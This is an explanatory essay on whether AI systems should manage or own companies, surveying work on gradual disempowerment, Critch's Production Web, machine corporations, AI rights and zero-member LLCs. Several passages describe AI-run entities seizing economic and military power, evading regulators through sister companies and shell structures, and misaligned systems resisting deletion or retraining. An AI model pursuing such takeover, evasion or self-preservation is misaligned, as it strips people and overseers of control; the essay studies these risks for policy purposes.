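However, the faster firm has owners too. If its manager is loyal, they end up rich, and people as a group have lost nothing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this point about competition in general, arguing that there is no apparent reason why competition would push AI systems to own capital. A human owner could compete just as well by letting AI systems make as much money as possible for them without oversight. That works if the owner can trust the system. Otherwise, the owner who gives up review outcompetes the others, but the company may then stop paying them.

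A later exchange about gradual disempowerment returned to this problem. One participant imagined two teams of people and AI systems, where only the more powerful team survives the week. The first team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. He predicted that the first team would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power. His opponent argued that people can safely hand over decisions as long as they still get to spend the profits, and that few of those in charge would knowingly agree to a structure that took the profits away.

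Christiano and Critch therefore disagree mainly about how much oversight costs in the early years, and hardly at all about the cost of dividends. Christiano's answer depends on whether alignment research succeeds. If it does, owners can safely stop checking their AI managers, and the cost of oversight falls to almost nothing. Critch expects firms to adopt AI managers as soon as they are reliable enough to give each firm an advantage over its rivals, which may be well before they can safely work without supervision.

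In the intermediate case, AI systems aren't trying to seize power but aren't quite loyal either. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats this as the most distinctive version of the danger. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models for sale. Customers benefit from systems that serve them imperfectly, and gradually persuade themselves that this is fine. But the paper doubts that this situation would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. Either they would be loyal enough to make progress, with each improvement helping with the next, or they would be so misaligned that the danger was an ordinary AI takeover.

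### How much firms delegate now

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that companies will give up human review in small steps. AI systems first handle emails and administrative work. Each gain in efficiency makes the company more dependent on them, and eventually it seems inevitable that they will replace human managers, for the same competitive reasons that Critch gives. This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how many companies have given up human review, or to what extent.

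Current company practice is more mixed. Delivery platforms have algorithms manage their workers but have kept their human executives. Imas and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI agents coordinated poorly with each other, which gives companies a practical reason to keep people involved.

None of this shows how much faster a company grows when it drops human review, which Christiano and Critch would need to know. To estimate it, someone would have to follow similar companies with and without review for several years and subtract the cost of mistakes that a reviewer would have caught.

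## The view that AI ownership is the dangerous step

Critch and Christiano disagree about whether an AI manager would keep paying Ruth, but in both accounts she still owns most of Larkfield. She can replace the director and have the manager dismissed, however long she has ignored the company. Other writers think the real danger begins when no person is left who can do this.

Their strongest argument is that mistakes are harder to undo when a company has no human owners. A careless owner may start to worry, sell to a stricter one, or leave her shares to a daughter who takes an interest. None of this can happen if Larkfield has no owners. By default, the company also has no end date, so nobody has to decide again who should control it. Its AI system can use all the profit to buy other companies. Each purchase takes a little more of the economy out of human ownership, and only a government could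 take it back.

Ownership also affects who answers for harm. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that ordinary corporate liability can handle such a case, but doesn't cover an AI agent with no owner.

### The Production Web with AI owners

The most detailed story with AI owners is Version 1d of the Production Web, the last in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency called GasCoin and wants people to trade in it. On the same day, it releases free software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use this to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), ventures in which programs on a blockchain control the rules and funds. Each DAO searches the web for companies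 that could profit from dealing with one another, introduces them by email and takes a commission in GasCoin. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

Most of the DAOs soon find that better bargaining software would earn them more, so they buy computing power from human companies to develop it. By day 90, many can deal very reliably with human institutions, including the stock market, and can infer private information from public clues. One DAO sets up anonymous news sites that publish true information about companies, selected to make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, the DAOs do business with almost every major company. Several then hire mining and construction firms to start on large, well-defended facilities.

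In the second half of the year, a DAO that has done well on the stock market buys controlling stakes in many large property companies. It hires about 100,000 carpenters, almost a tenth of the world's total, and gradually replaces them with robots. By the end of the year it is building 100,000 free houses a day. House prices fall, but homeowners who might object get free cars and yachts, and nearly everyone is delighted.

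Early in the second year, a DAO uses persuasion and visits from armed drones to get the leaders of every nuclear-armed state to give up their nuclear weapons. Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. People then die out for the same reason as in the slower versions.

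Only some of these steps require property that the law would recognise:

| Step | What the DAO needs | Would a ban on AI ownership stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Earning commissions in GasCoin | The digital key to its funds | Probably not, since anyone with the key can spend the money |
| Buying computing power | Money and a willing supplier | Only if suppliers had to check who was buying |
| Publishing selected news | A small sum for web hosting | No |
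| Ordering mines and defended factories | Land, permits and a lot of money | Yes, unless a person or company acted for the DAO |
| Buying controlling shares | An entry on the share register | Yes, with the same exception |
| Threatening leaders and covering the Earth with factories | Weapons and machines | No, since by then nobody could enforce the ban |

Legal ownership therefore matters most in the middle of the story, from about the fourth month to the twelfth. Before that, a DAO can operate with just a password, and afterwards it can rely on weapons.

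Critch wrote Version 1d to illustrate how the same process might unfold quickly, not to show that AI ownership is dangerous, and the story never explains how a program becomes a company's registered shareholder. If each DAO belonged to the developer who built it, the software could still do nearly everything in the story. But by the fourth month the developers would have a fortune, and some would presumably take money out. The police would also have dozens of people to question about the news sites. This would slow the DAOs down but might not stop them, because the developers would be getting rich and everyone else would be getting a free house.

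### Why ownerless companies might do well in crime

Critch's DAOs are popular until they are too strong to stop. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, expected trouble much sooner. An algorithmic entity is a company or other legal entity with no human controller. The law professor Shawn Bayern had argued that anyone could create one by putting software in charge of a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form.

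In LoPucki's account, the company gives the software an identity. People might refuse to deal with a program, but they deal with companies all the time and rarely ask who is behind them. The software can also use the company's rights, which in the United States include the rights to own property, hire lawyers, resist unreasonable searches and spend money on political campaigns. It could then form more companies and put other programs in charge of them.

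LoPucki expects these entities to prosper first in crime, because that is where they have the greatest advantage over companies that people control. In honest business, an ownerless courier would compete with Larkfield on price and speed, where having no owner would help only a little. Human criminals can go to prison, and so can their accomplices, who may confess to avoid it. But software has no body to arrest and no fear of death, and it can copy itself or give up one copy to save the rest. LoPucki's most lurid example is an ownerless company that finds customers for hired killers and launders its commission through layers of shell companies.

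Company law makes such a business hard to stop. American states compete to sell company charters, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another. LoPucki argues that this competition pushes states towards having no meaningful regulation. In 2018, most states also sold charters to anonymous companies, so they couldn't have found out which companies a human controlled.

The argument makes a stronger case for what ownerless companies would be good at than for what they would do. LoPucki's evidence that software could support itself was thin, consisting largely of AI wins at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go and a list of proposed businesses such as bike rental. The software would also have to be willing to break the law, since being impossible to arrest is no advantage to an AI system that refuses to launder money. But a drug dealer who needs a money launderer will keep looking until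 some system agrees, so a few willing systems might be enough to supply the whole market.

### Thousands of sister companies

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) comes to a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Most of the paper is about whether AI systems deserve to be legal persons, and it argues that current systems don't because they lack the right kind of consciousness. But companies can be legal persons without being conscious. The paper traces this idea to Pope Innocent IV's 1250 commentary on church law, which is traditionally credited with the notion of a fictional person. That notion explained how monasteries could have certain rights although they had no souls.

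An AI system could therefore obtain a company's rights without any legislature deciding to grant them. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, calls this a massive shortcut. The system only has to run a company to use whatever rights the company has, including the right to fund election campaigns. At least four US states prohibit AI personhood, but as Markovic points out, a machine corporation would be an ordinary company run by software, so these bans offer little protection.

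Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* quotes a warning about corporations that lobby politicians and sue people when "there is no human behind". It distinguishes "thin" personhood, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from "thick" personhood, which adds the vote and free speech. The distinction is less clear in the United States, because companies there already have some rights to speak and to spend money on politics.

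In Hoel and Aguirre's main scenario, as Markovic reports it, thousands of machine corporations register in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state that already permits DAOs, and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator goes after one, the group immediately files court challenges, moves any assets within the regulator's reach to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker runs many fake identities on a network, though here each identity is a registered company that can sue.

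If a regulator needs six months to close one of these companies and the group needs a day to replace it, doubling the regulator's staff would make almost no difference. The regulator would have to act against the whole group at once, which would require proving that the companies belong together.

Proving a crime would be hard too. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended. In a machine corporation, the evidence of intent would be in the AI system's records of its own reasoning, which could run to millions or even billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in formats that people find harder to read.

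### What prison adds to a fine

Hoel and Aguirre argue that a machine corporation can break the law whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected fines, whereas people who run a company must also consider the risk of prison.

Suppose a company can make $10 million by dumping chemical waste in a river. The fine is $30 million, and the chance of detection is 20 per cent. In millions of dollars, its expected gain is

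10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4

A machine corporation that cares only about money will dump the waste, because it gains $4 million on average by doing so. If it also had to give back the $10 million whenever it was caught, it would still gain $2 million on average.

Now suppose a human manager makes the decision and would go to prison if the company were caught. If she treated the company's money as her own, the threat would stop her only if she thought prison was worse than losing $20 million, since a 20 per cent chance of losing $20 million cancels the $4 million gain. But most managers don't keep the company's profits. If dumping the waste would earn her a $500,000 bonus and the company would pay the fine, she would refuse if prison seemed worse to her than losing $2.5 million. Prison deters her more easily in this case because she would serve the whole sentence but receive only a small part of the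 profit.

Larger fines may not make up for the missing prison sentence, because nobody can collect more than a company has. At these odds, any fine above $50 million would make the crime unprofitable if the company could pay it. But if the machine corporation has moved all but $1 million to its sister companies, its expected penalty is $200,000, whether the fine is $50 million or $5 billion. Even if regulators caught it every time, it would lose $1 million and the group would keep the other $9 million.

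The group's size also makes its fines a fairly predictable business expense. Someone with a single company faces a one-in-five chance of ruin and may well decide not to commit the crime. If 1,000 machine corporations each commit it once, and each has the money to pay its fine, regulators will catch about 200 of them. The group will pay about $6 billion in fines and still make about $4 billion.

### Shell companies and the power to dissolve them

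People already hide money well without AI. *Bahamas bank chair helped Kuwaiti official hide $31.5M in bribes* (Rowley, 2026) reports on a United Kingdom civil judgment about that scheme. LoPucki notes that terrorists, money launderers and corrupt officials benefit from lax company law. Machine corporations would make such schemes cheaper and remove the people from them. At present, a scheme needs bankers, lawyers and directors, who expect payment, may talk, and can be named in a court judgment.

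Splitting a business into many companies doesn't require AI ownership either. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum 2026) presents a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank on what would happen if AI systems became legal persons. Because an AI entity would cost almost nothing to create, its owners could divide their activities among many entities with very little money in each. A rule that every entity must hold a minimum amount of capital would then be ineffective. Many of the entities would also run on the same AI model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once. In Zucca's analysis, the owners do the splitting, and they could be ordinary people.

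*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that states create companies and can dissolve them, whereas humans are born with rights that no state may revoke. On this view, switching off an AI-run company raises no special problem, because a government can end the company's legal existence.

That is a good answer when there is one company and the state that chartered it wants to dissolve it. It works less well in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario. Delaware can't dissolve a company chartered in the Marshall Islands, although American courts could seize its US assets. Hoel and Aguirre admit they haven't worked out how far one jurisdiction could go in restricting companies formed in another. Dissolving a company also doesn't delete its software, which might still have the keys to a digital currency wallet.

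Cutting off the companies' money might be more effective than dissolving them one at a time. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that the Financial Action Task Force could update its international standards against money laundering so that banks refuse to serve machine corporations. In Critch's story this might work for the first few months, while the DAOs still depend on human suppliers who want ordinary money. It would be much less useful once the DAOs had their own mines and factories.

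### An owner who isn't paying attention

A more serious difficulty for this view is that the problem of punishment starts before people lose ownership. Hoel and Aguirre define a machine corporation by its lack of human control, so Larkfield could become one while Ruth and Ana still held every share. Suppose its AI manager saves money by pouring used engine oil into a drain. Nobody can imprison the system, and Ana may escape prison too if the offence requires knowledge or intent, because she didn't know what it was doing. The threat of prison then no longer works, even though Larkfield has two human owners and a human director.

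The law could also restore the threat without changing who owns anything, by making someone answer for the AI system's decisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Australian company law, under which anyone who takes part in a corporation's decisions or can significantly affect its finances counts as an officer, so the people who control a corporation can suffer the consequences when it breaks the law. Argentina's bill for AI-run companies also relies on a human. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill requires a promoter with unlimited liability. Hoel and Aguirre want a national registry that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor, and want developers to bear more of the liability for agents whose reasoning people can't read.

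These rules would be weaker against a nominee such as Colin, who signs whatever Larkfield's system sends him for $500 a month. He would risk prison for decisions he doesn't make, so the threat wouldn't directly influence the system that makes them, but he would want more pay if he understood the risk. If he faced a 20 per cent chance of prison each year and thought prison as bad as losing $2.5 million, he would want at least $500,000 a year. A company that expected to make $4 million from a crime could afford that, but one that expected to make $400,000 couldn't. If Colin didn't understand the risk, he would still work for little money.

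AI ownership therefore matters less for deterrence than it first seems. It matters more for whether people can regain control of a company. Ruth has the right to take back control of a company she has neglected, but nobody has that right over a company without owners. Whether this leads to catastrophe depends partly on how quickly ownerless companies could grow.

Suppose the ownerless companies start with 0.1 per cent of the world's capital, reinvest everything and grow at 10 per cent a year, while companies with human owners pay out a little and grow at 9 per cent. The ownerless companies would need about 750 years to reach half of the total. If they grew at 20 per cent and the others at 10 per cent, they would need about 80 years. Paying no dividends isn't enough to take over an economy in any period that matters for these stories. The ownerless companies would have to be much better at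 business, and it isn't obvious why they would be, since Ruth could use the same AI manager. They might do better through crime, or by lobbying for rules that suit them.

Growth would also make them easier to punish. A shell company can move its money to a sister company in an afternoon, but a courier with $500 million in depots and vans can't easily move them out of a court's reach. A fine of more than $50 million would make the dumping in the earlier example unprofitable for the courier, whether or not anybody owned the company.

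## The view that AI ownership would make people safer

A large enough fine can deter a courier company because it has depots and vans to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply the same idea to AI systems in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. No penalty can make an AI system worse off if it owns nothing and expects its developer to delete it. They would therefore give AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to hold property, and to sue anyone who wrongfully harms them. They propose these rights to keep people alive, whether or not AI systems deserve them.

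The proposal concerns misaligned systems of very roughly human ability that can plan ahead. Such a system could do enormous harm, but it couldn't be sure of winning a fight with humanity.

### Why each side would strike first

Under current law, developers own their AI systems and may alter or delete them. Suppose a system's goals overlap with its developer's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent. The developer has good reason to delete the first system, and the system has good reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals once it is deleted. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with the developer, so the system has to treat people in general as its opponents. The developer gets the whole benefit of the deletion but bears only part of the risk that the system fights back.

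Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, people and AI systems. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. People attack by deleting, retraining or totally controlling the AI systems, and the AI systems attack by permanently disempowering or destroying humanity. In each cell below, the first number is what the AI systems get and the second is what people get.

| | People attack | People leave AI systems alone |
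|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems leave people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people keep the peace, the AI systems get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If people attack, the systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. The systems do better by attacking whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 if both had kept the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

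The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. The order reflects assumptions that the winner takes what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys resources, and that attacking is better than having to defend. These assumptions are open to doubt. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500, for example, neither side would gain by breaking the peace, and peace could last without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

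### Why protection from harm would not be enough

A simpler remedy would be to forbid people to delete AI systems or change their goals without good reason, much as anti-cruelty laws protect animals. In Salib and Goldstein's model, people would respond by exploiting the systems. For example, a developer might keep an old system but give nearly all of that system's computers to a successor. The AI systems would get 1,500 by accepting this and 1,000 by fighting. People would get 3,500 by exploiting the systems and 3,000 otherwise, so neither side would gain by changing course.

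This peace breaks down if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI systems still need more than 1,000 to put up with exploitation, and people still need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the systems to leaving them alone. Together, these exceed the 3,999 available, so no level of protection satisfies both sides, and they go back to attacking.

AI systems might not believe the promise anyway, because they would know that people had reasons to break it. Each protection requires people to give something up, so they would always be tempted to withdraw it. If people also expected AI systems to grow stronger, they would have a reason to attack while they could still win.

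### From one fight to many trades

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI system that models proteins well might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. At present, the buyer could take the vaccine and refuse to provide the computing time, or the system's developer could confiscate that time. A right to contract would let the system sue for the promised computing time, and a right to property would let it keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue people who damage it, since otherwise they could get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

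Courts can enforce a contract between people and AI systems for a vaccine, but not a promise not to attack each other, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, and a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001.

That sum treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this isn't always true. Suppose each trade has a probability p of being the last, perhaps because a new government might repeal the rights. The expected value of trading is then 3/p, and it exceeds 5,000 only if

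p < 3 / 5,000 = 0.0006

If trading has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending after each trade, it is worth 30,000 and peace is the better choice. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, trading is worth only 3,000, and waiting longer doesn't help. More valuable trades would make peace easier to sustain, but both sides would still have to expect peace to last.

Even when trade is worth more than conflict, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore want legislators to grant the rights early, while people could still dominate AI systems at little risk. This would be a believable sign that people intended to trade, because they would have to give up a real advantage.

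They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but neither side in either case could copy itself or expect to become vastly more capable than the other.

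The model also has only one AI player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic, because copies of the first human-level system might share its goals and act together. In a multipolar world, many AI players can trade with one another. The automated companies in Critch's Production Web eventually get everything they need from such trade. Rights to contract and property would then give each company a reason to stay at peace with its trading partners, but those partners might no longer include people.

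### What people would have to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights would stop protecting people who had nothing left to offer. People could sell land, computers and other resources only once. After that they would have to sell their work.

People might still be able to sell their work even if AI systems were better at every task. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires her, because doing the return herself would cost $500 in lost fees. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns, although Alice is faster at them. Similarly, an AI system that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers. It could steer repair robots itself, but the computing time would be worth more to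 it if spent on primes.

This argument works only if AI systems are short of something that people don't need. People can live without advanced chips, so a system short of chips could trade energy or vaccine formulas for them. A system short of energy would have less reason to keep people alive, since they need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

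Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. In Imas and colleagues' simulations, specialists kept their jobs alongside a better AI only when they would work for much less than the AI cost to run. Salib and Goldstein think people could become very rich by working for AI systems, but don't claim this is certain.

### When the stronger side could just take everything

A much stronger party may prefer seizing to trading. Salib and Goldstein reply that conquest destroys resources. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each would end up with 40 per cent on average. Both would therefore prefer a peaceful division that gave them more.

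The same arithmetic is less comforting when the sides are unequal. If the AI systems had a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, they could expect to gain 76 per cent by fighting, so people could keep at most 24 per cent in a peaceful deal. If the systems had a 99 per cent chance and the war would destroy only 2 per cent, people could keep at most about 3 per cent. Trade would make the total larger and give both sides more to lose from war. But peace could last through a large shift in power while people's share of resources kept falling.

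AI systems might use the money they earned to bring about that shift, by buying computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI system could lose its property or its right to trade if it invested in weapons or improved its own abilities without human oversight. They also think that rights to privacy, self-improvement and unrestricted copying would make people less safe. As a last resort, people could build a mechanism to cripple the production of advanced chips if they were losing a war, so that AI systems would gain less from conquest. If a system were already strong enough to win with almost no losses, Salib and Goldstein think that people would lose with or without AI rights.

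AI systems' rights would be hard to take back once the systems were part of everyday business. Salib and Goldstein still expect people to unite to withdraw those rights after something frightening, such as a failed takeover. They may be right about an attempted coup, but a gradual loss of control might never frighten enough people at once.

### The A-corp and the problem of telling AI systems apart

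These duties would work only if a court could tell which AI system had broken them. Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel address this problem. They imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult systems from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents visit because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and it is unclear which of the others made the decision or how many separate AI agents there were.

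The A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run, is meant to make both the person and the AI agent identifiable. A public register would list each A-corp's human owners and the digital keys that its managers use. Before accepting an order, a supplier would check the buyer's certificate against the register, which would take a fraction of a second. A manager could let one copy of itself spend up to $100 and let another only read the network settings. Investigators could trace each act through these permissions to the A-corp and its owners. An A-corp couldn't escape liability by arguing that a subordinate program had exceeded its authority, though its owners would have the usual limited liability.

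A court has to take away something the AI agent needs to punish the agent as well. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI system can't run without computing power, which the A-corp would own or pay for. A manager would therefore be careful about sharing its keys. Suppose the user has told one copy of a system to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the keys, it might let the other copy compare taxis to the airport, but not spend money freely.

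Managers that trusted the wrong systems would lose their assets, and their A-corps would run out of computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals, so that a fine on the company would penalize the systems with the most influence over its actions. No A-corps exist yet, though, and human firms can survive for years with managers who want different things, so competition might take a long time to produce such agents.

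The scheme would also need wide adoption, because some people, such as money launderers, won't want to check certificates, and others, such as pedestrians hit by a van, don't get the chance. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require AI agents to act through registered A-corps, and to penalise businesses that deal with unregistered ones.

A common worry in AI safety is that a system might behave well until it was strong enough to turn on people, and that an A-corp could give it the resources to do so. Arbel and colleagues answer that such a system would try to get resources anyway, by less visible means. If it held them through an A-corp, regulators could watch the assets, and a court could confiscate them or dissolve the company. The system would also have a lawful way to pursue its goals, and so less reason to look for an unlawful one.

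This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a sudden betrayal. It helps less if people lose control slowly while thousands of A-corps obey the law and get richer, because a court would have no grounds for taking their assets. The human owners would then be the main safeguard, and they might pay no more attention than Ruth does.

Human ownership also weakens the case for peace through trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, AI systems have a reason to keep the peace because they can keep what they earn. But an A-corp belongs to people, and if its owner could empty the account or replace the manager at will, a misaligned manager would have little to lose. The law could limit what the owner may take, but the stricter the limits, the closer the AI system would come to being the owner in practice. Salib and Goldstein's original argument therefore works only if AI systems securely control some property,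 rather than just managing it for other people.

### Ships and holding companies

An A-corp always has a human owner, but some AI agents might not. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate and grant for practical reasons, without first settling whether AI systems are conscious. One such reason is to create an "individual" that a court can penalise. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, describes two cases from that paper, the "escaped AI" that acts beyond its owner's control and the "orphan AI" whose owner has disappeared.

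Leibo and colleagues use maritime law's treatment of ships as a model for such agents. In many countries, a person with a claim arising from a ship's voyage can sue the ship itself. A court can hold the ship in port and sell it to pay the claim, even if the owner is abroad or unknown. Similarly, someone harmed by an orphaned AI agent could sue the agent and collect from its digital wallet or its prepaid computing time.

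This would add little in Larkfield's case, because the injured pedestrian can already sue the company. It would matter more for software that has money but no company. However, a ship eventually has to come into port, while software can move its money and copy itself to another country within minutes. The maritime approach also has a narrower purpose than Salib and Goldstein's. It gives the victim something to sue, and can do so without giving the agent a general right to own property.

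Brensing proposes two layers of companies to keep people in control of the AI system. The AI system runs an operating company that may act only for a stated purpose. People control a holding company, which owns the operating company and bears the ultimate liability. Ruth and Ana might own Larkfield Holdings, which would own the delivery firm. If the AI system started to buy mines, the holding company could stop it or close the firm. Brensing presents this as a middle way between Shawn Bayern's argument that software could run an LLC and LoPucki's call to prevent it. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is in development.

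Brensing wants cooperation between people and AI systems to replace the usual emphasis on control, but this structure gives people the final say. That makes mistakes easier to reverse. It also gives an AI system that fears replacement much the same reason to resist as it has now, unless the holding company can credibly promise to leave it something.

### Many small companies and one shared defect

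All the proposals that rely on penalties work only if the company or agent has enough to lose. Zucca warns, in the paper that Solum presents, that an owner can get around this by splitting up the business. Suppose Larkfield's assets are worth $1 million and Ruth divides them equally among forty companies with one van each. A pedestrian with a $3 million judgment could then collect only $25,000 from the company whose van hit him. If the law required at least four vans per company, he could collect $100,000, only a tenth of what the undivided firm could have paid.

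Arbel and colleagues doubt that AI systems would create an A-corp for every copy of themselves, because each would need registration and capital and would get in the way of ordinary work. They note that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But subsidiaries are expensive because they need human staff and separate accounts, and software could do most of that work for very little money. Arbel and colleagues still want courts to be quick to hold owners liable when they abuse the corporate form. Zucca would go further by combining the liabilities of all AI entities under common control, so that the pedestrian could collect from all forty companies.

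Pooling money against accidents wouldn't solve the problem of a shared defect. Suppose 1,000 independent couriers each have a 1 per cent chance of a $3 million accident in a year. If the accidents are unrelated, there will be about ten, and the couriers can cover them by paying about $30,000 each into a common fund. But if they all use the same AI model, and a defect causes all of them to have such an accident on the same day, the bill is $3 billion and the fund holds only about $30 million.

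Capital requirements may not help either. One standard used in insurance regulation requires a firm to have a 99.5 per cent probability of being able to pay its debts over a year, which allows a 1 in 200 chance of failure. If the shared defect had a 1 in 300 chance of appearing in any year, a courier could meet the standard without setting anything aside for it. The courier would also get almost no reward for helping to prevent the defect.

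Developers are in the best position to prevent defects in their models, but Zucca finds that under current liability rules they bear only a small fraction of the resulting harm. He would make them liable for these defects and require them to hold enough capital to pay. If nobody could observe how much safety work a developer did, that developer would have to bear the full harm its defects caused.

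A shared model could also weaken the incentive to keep the peace that property is supposed to give AI systems. Copies with the same goals might act together even while running companies for a thousand different owners, so a fine on one company would cost the group very little. Salib and Goldstein warn that easy coordination among copies could stop the rights from protecting people. Adding up the liabilities of companies with the same owner wouldn't help here, because these companies have different owners. The developer would still be liable if a defect in the model caused the harm.

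## Whether existing company law already lets an AI system hold a firm

Salib, Goldstein and Arbel want legislators to give AI systems new rights or create a new kind of company for them. But law professor Shawn Bayern argues that software in the United States can already own property and make contracts through an ordinary LLC that has no human members.

*Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI under current law as "mere property", with no rights, duties or liability of its own. Larkfield's system can't own a van, because the system is legally something that Larkfield owns or rents.

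### Contracts that no person has read

The system can still buy fuel. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that covers deals made by "electronic agents", programs that act without a person checking each step. Under West Virginia's version, which the West Virginia Legislature publishes as *Automated transaction*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If Larkfield's system orders 2,000 litres of diesel from a supplier's system while Ana and the supplier's sales team are asleep, the order still binds both companies.

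The parties to that contract are Larkfield and the supplier. The model law's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. They thought programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts free to adapt if that happened. But the rule depends on somebody using the program. If software ordered diesel for itself, with no person or company behind it, the supplier would have nobody to sue for the price.

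In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page it linked to ruled this out, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity". He considered the chatbot just part of the website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02.

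A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the argument doesn't seem to have done better anywhere else. In 2025, California's legislators considered a bill to forbid it, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had used it successfully. The bill became California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which since January 2026 has denied this defence to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. The section creates no new liability, and victims must still prove the rest of their case. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another person shares the blame.

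Even if Larkfield had no owner, a Californian victim could sue Ruth if she had modified its system before she walked away, and she couldn't defend herself by blaming the system's autonomy. The victim would still have to find her and show that she had been careless or was liable for some other reason.

### How to empty an LLC

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the method in four steps. Suppose Ruth uses it to start a second delivery firm, Fernhill Vans. She registers Fernhill as an LLC and becomes its only member. She then adopts an operating agreement (the private contract that sets an LLC's internal rules) that requires Fernhill to do whatever a named AI system decides. Next, she transfers the vans, the computers and any rights in the software to Fernhill. Finally, she resigns as a member.

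Fernhill is now a zero-member LLC, a company whose last member has left and whose operating agreement directs it. Fernhill, not the AI system, is the legal person and owns the vans, but the agreement gives legal effect to the system's decisions. Companies already do something similar on a small scale. Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that a business may pay its owners by a formula that software calculates and no person fully understands, and the result is still enforceable.

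The software can be simple, like the broker for online storage that Bayern gives as one example. Fernhill would need some way to answer a lawsuit, since a company that doesn't respond loses by default, but before she left, Ruth could arrange for a lawyer to defend it.

The last step is difficult because LLC statutes usually have a rule for companies that run out of members. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, the basis for LLC law in more than twenty states, an LLC dissolves after "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Bayern's argument depends on this being a default rule, which an operating agreement can replace. The act lists the dissolution rules that no agreement can change, such as a court's power to dissolve a company, and the 90-day rule isn't among them. Ruth could therefore write in the operating agreement that Fernhill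 will continue indefinitely without members.

New York allows 180 days, or "such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", for the last member's legal representative to agree to continue the company and bring in a new member. Virginia sets no default limit. New York's rule gives Bayern less support than it seems to, because it suits a business whose owner has died better than one whose owner never wanted a successor.

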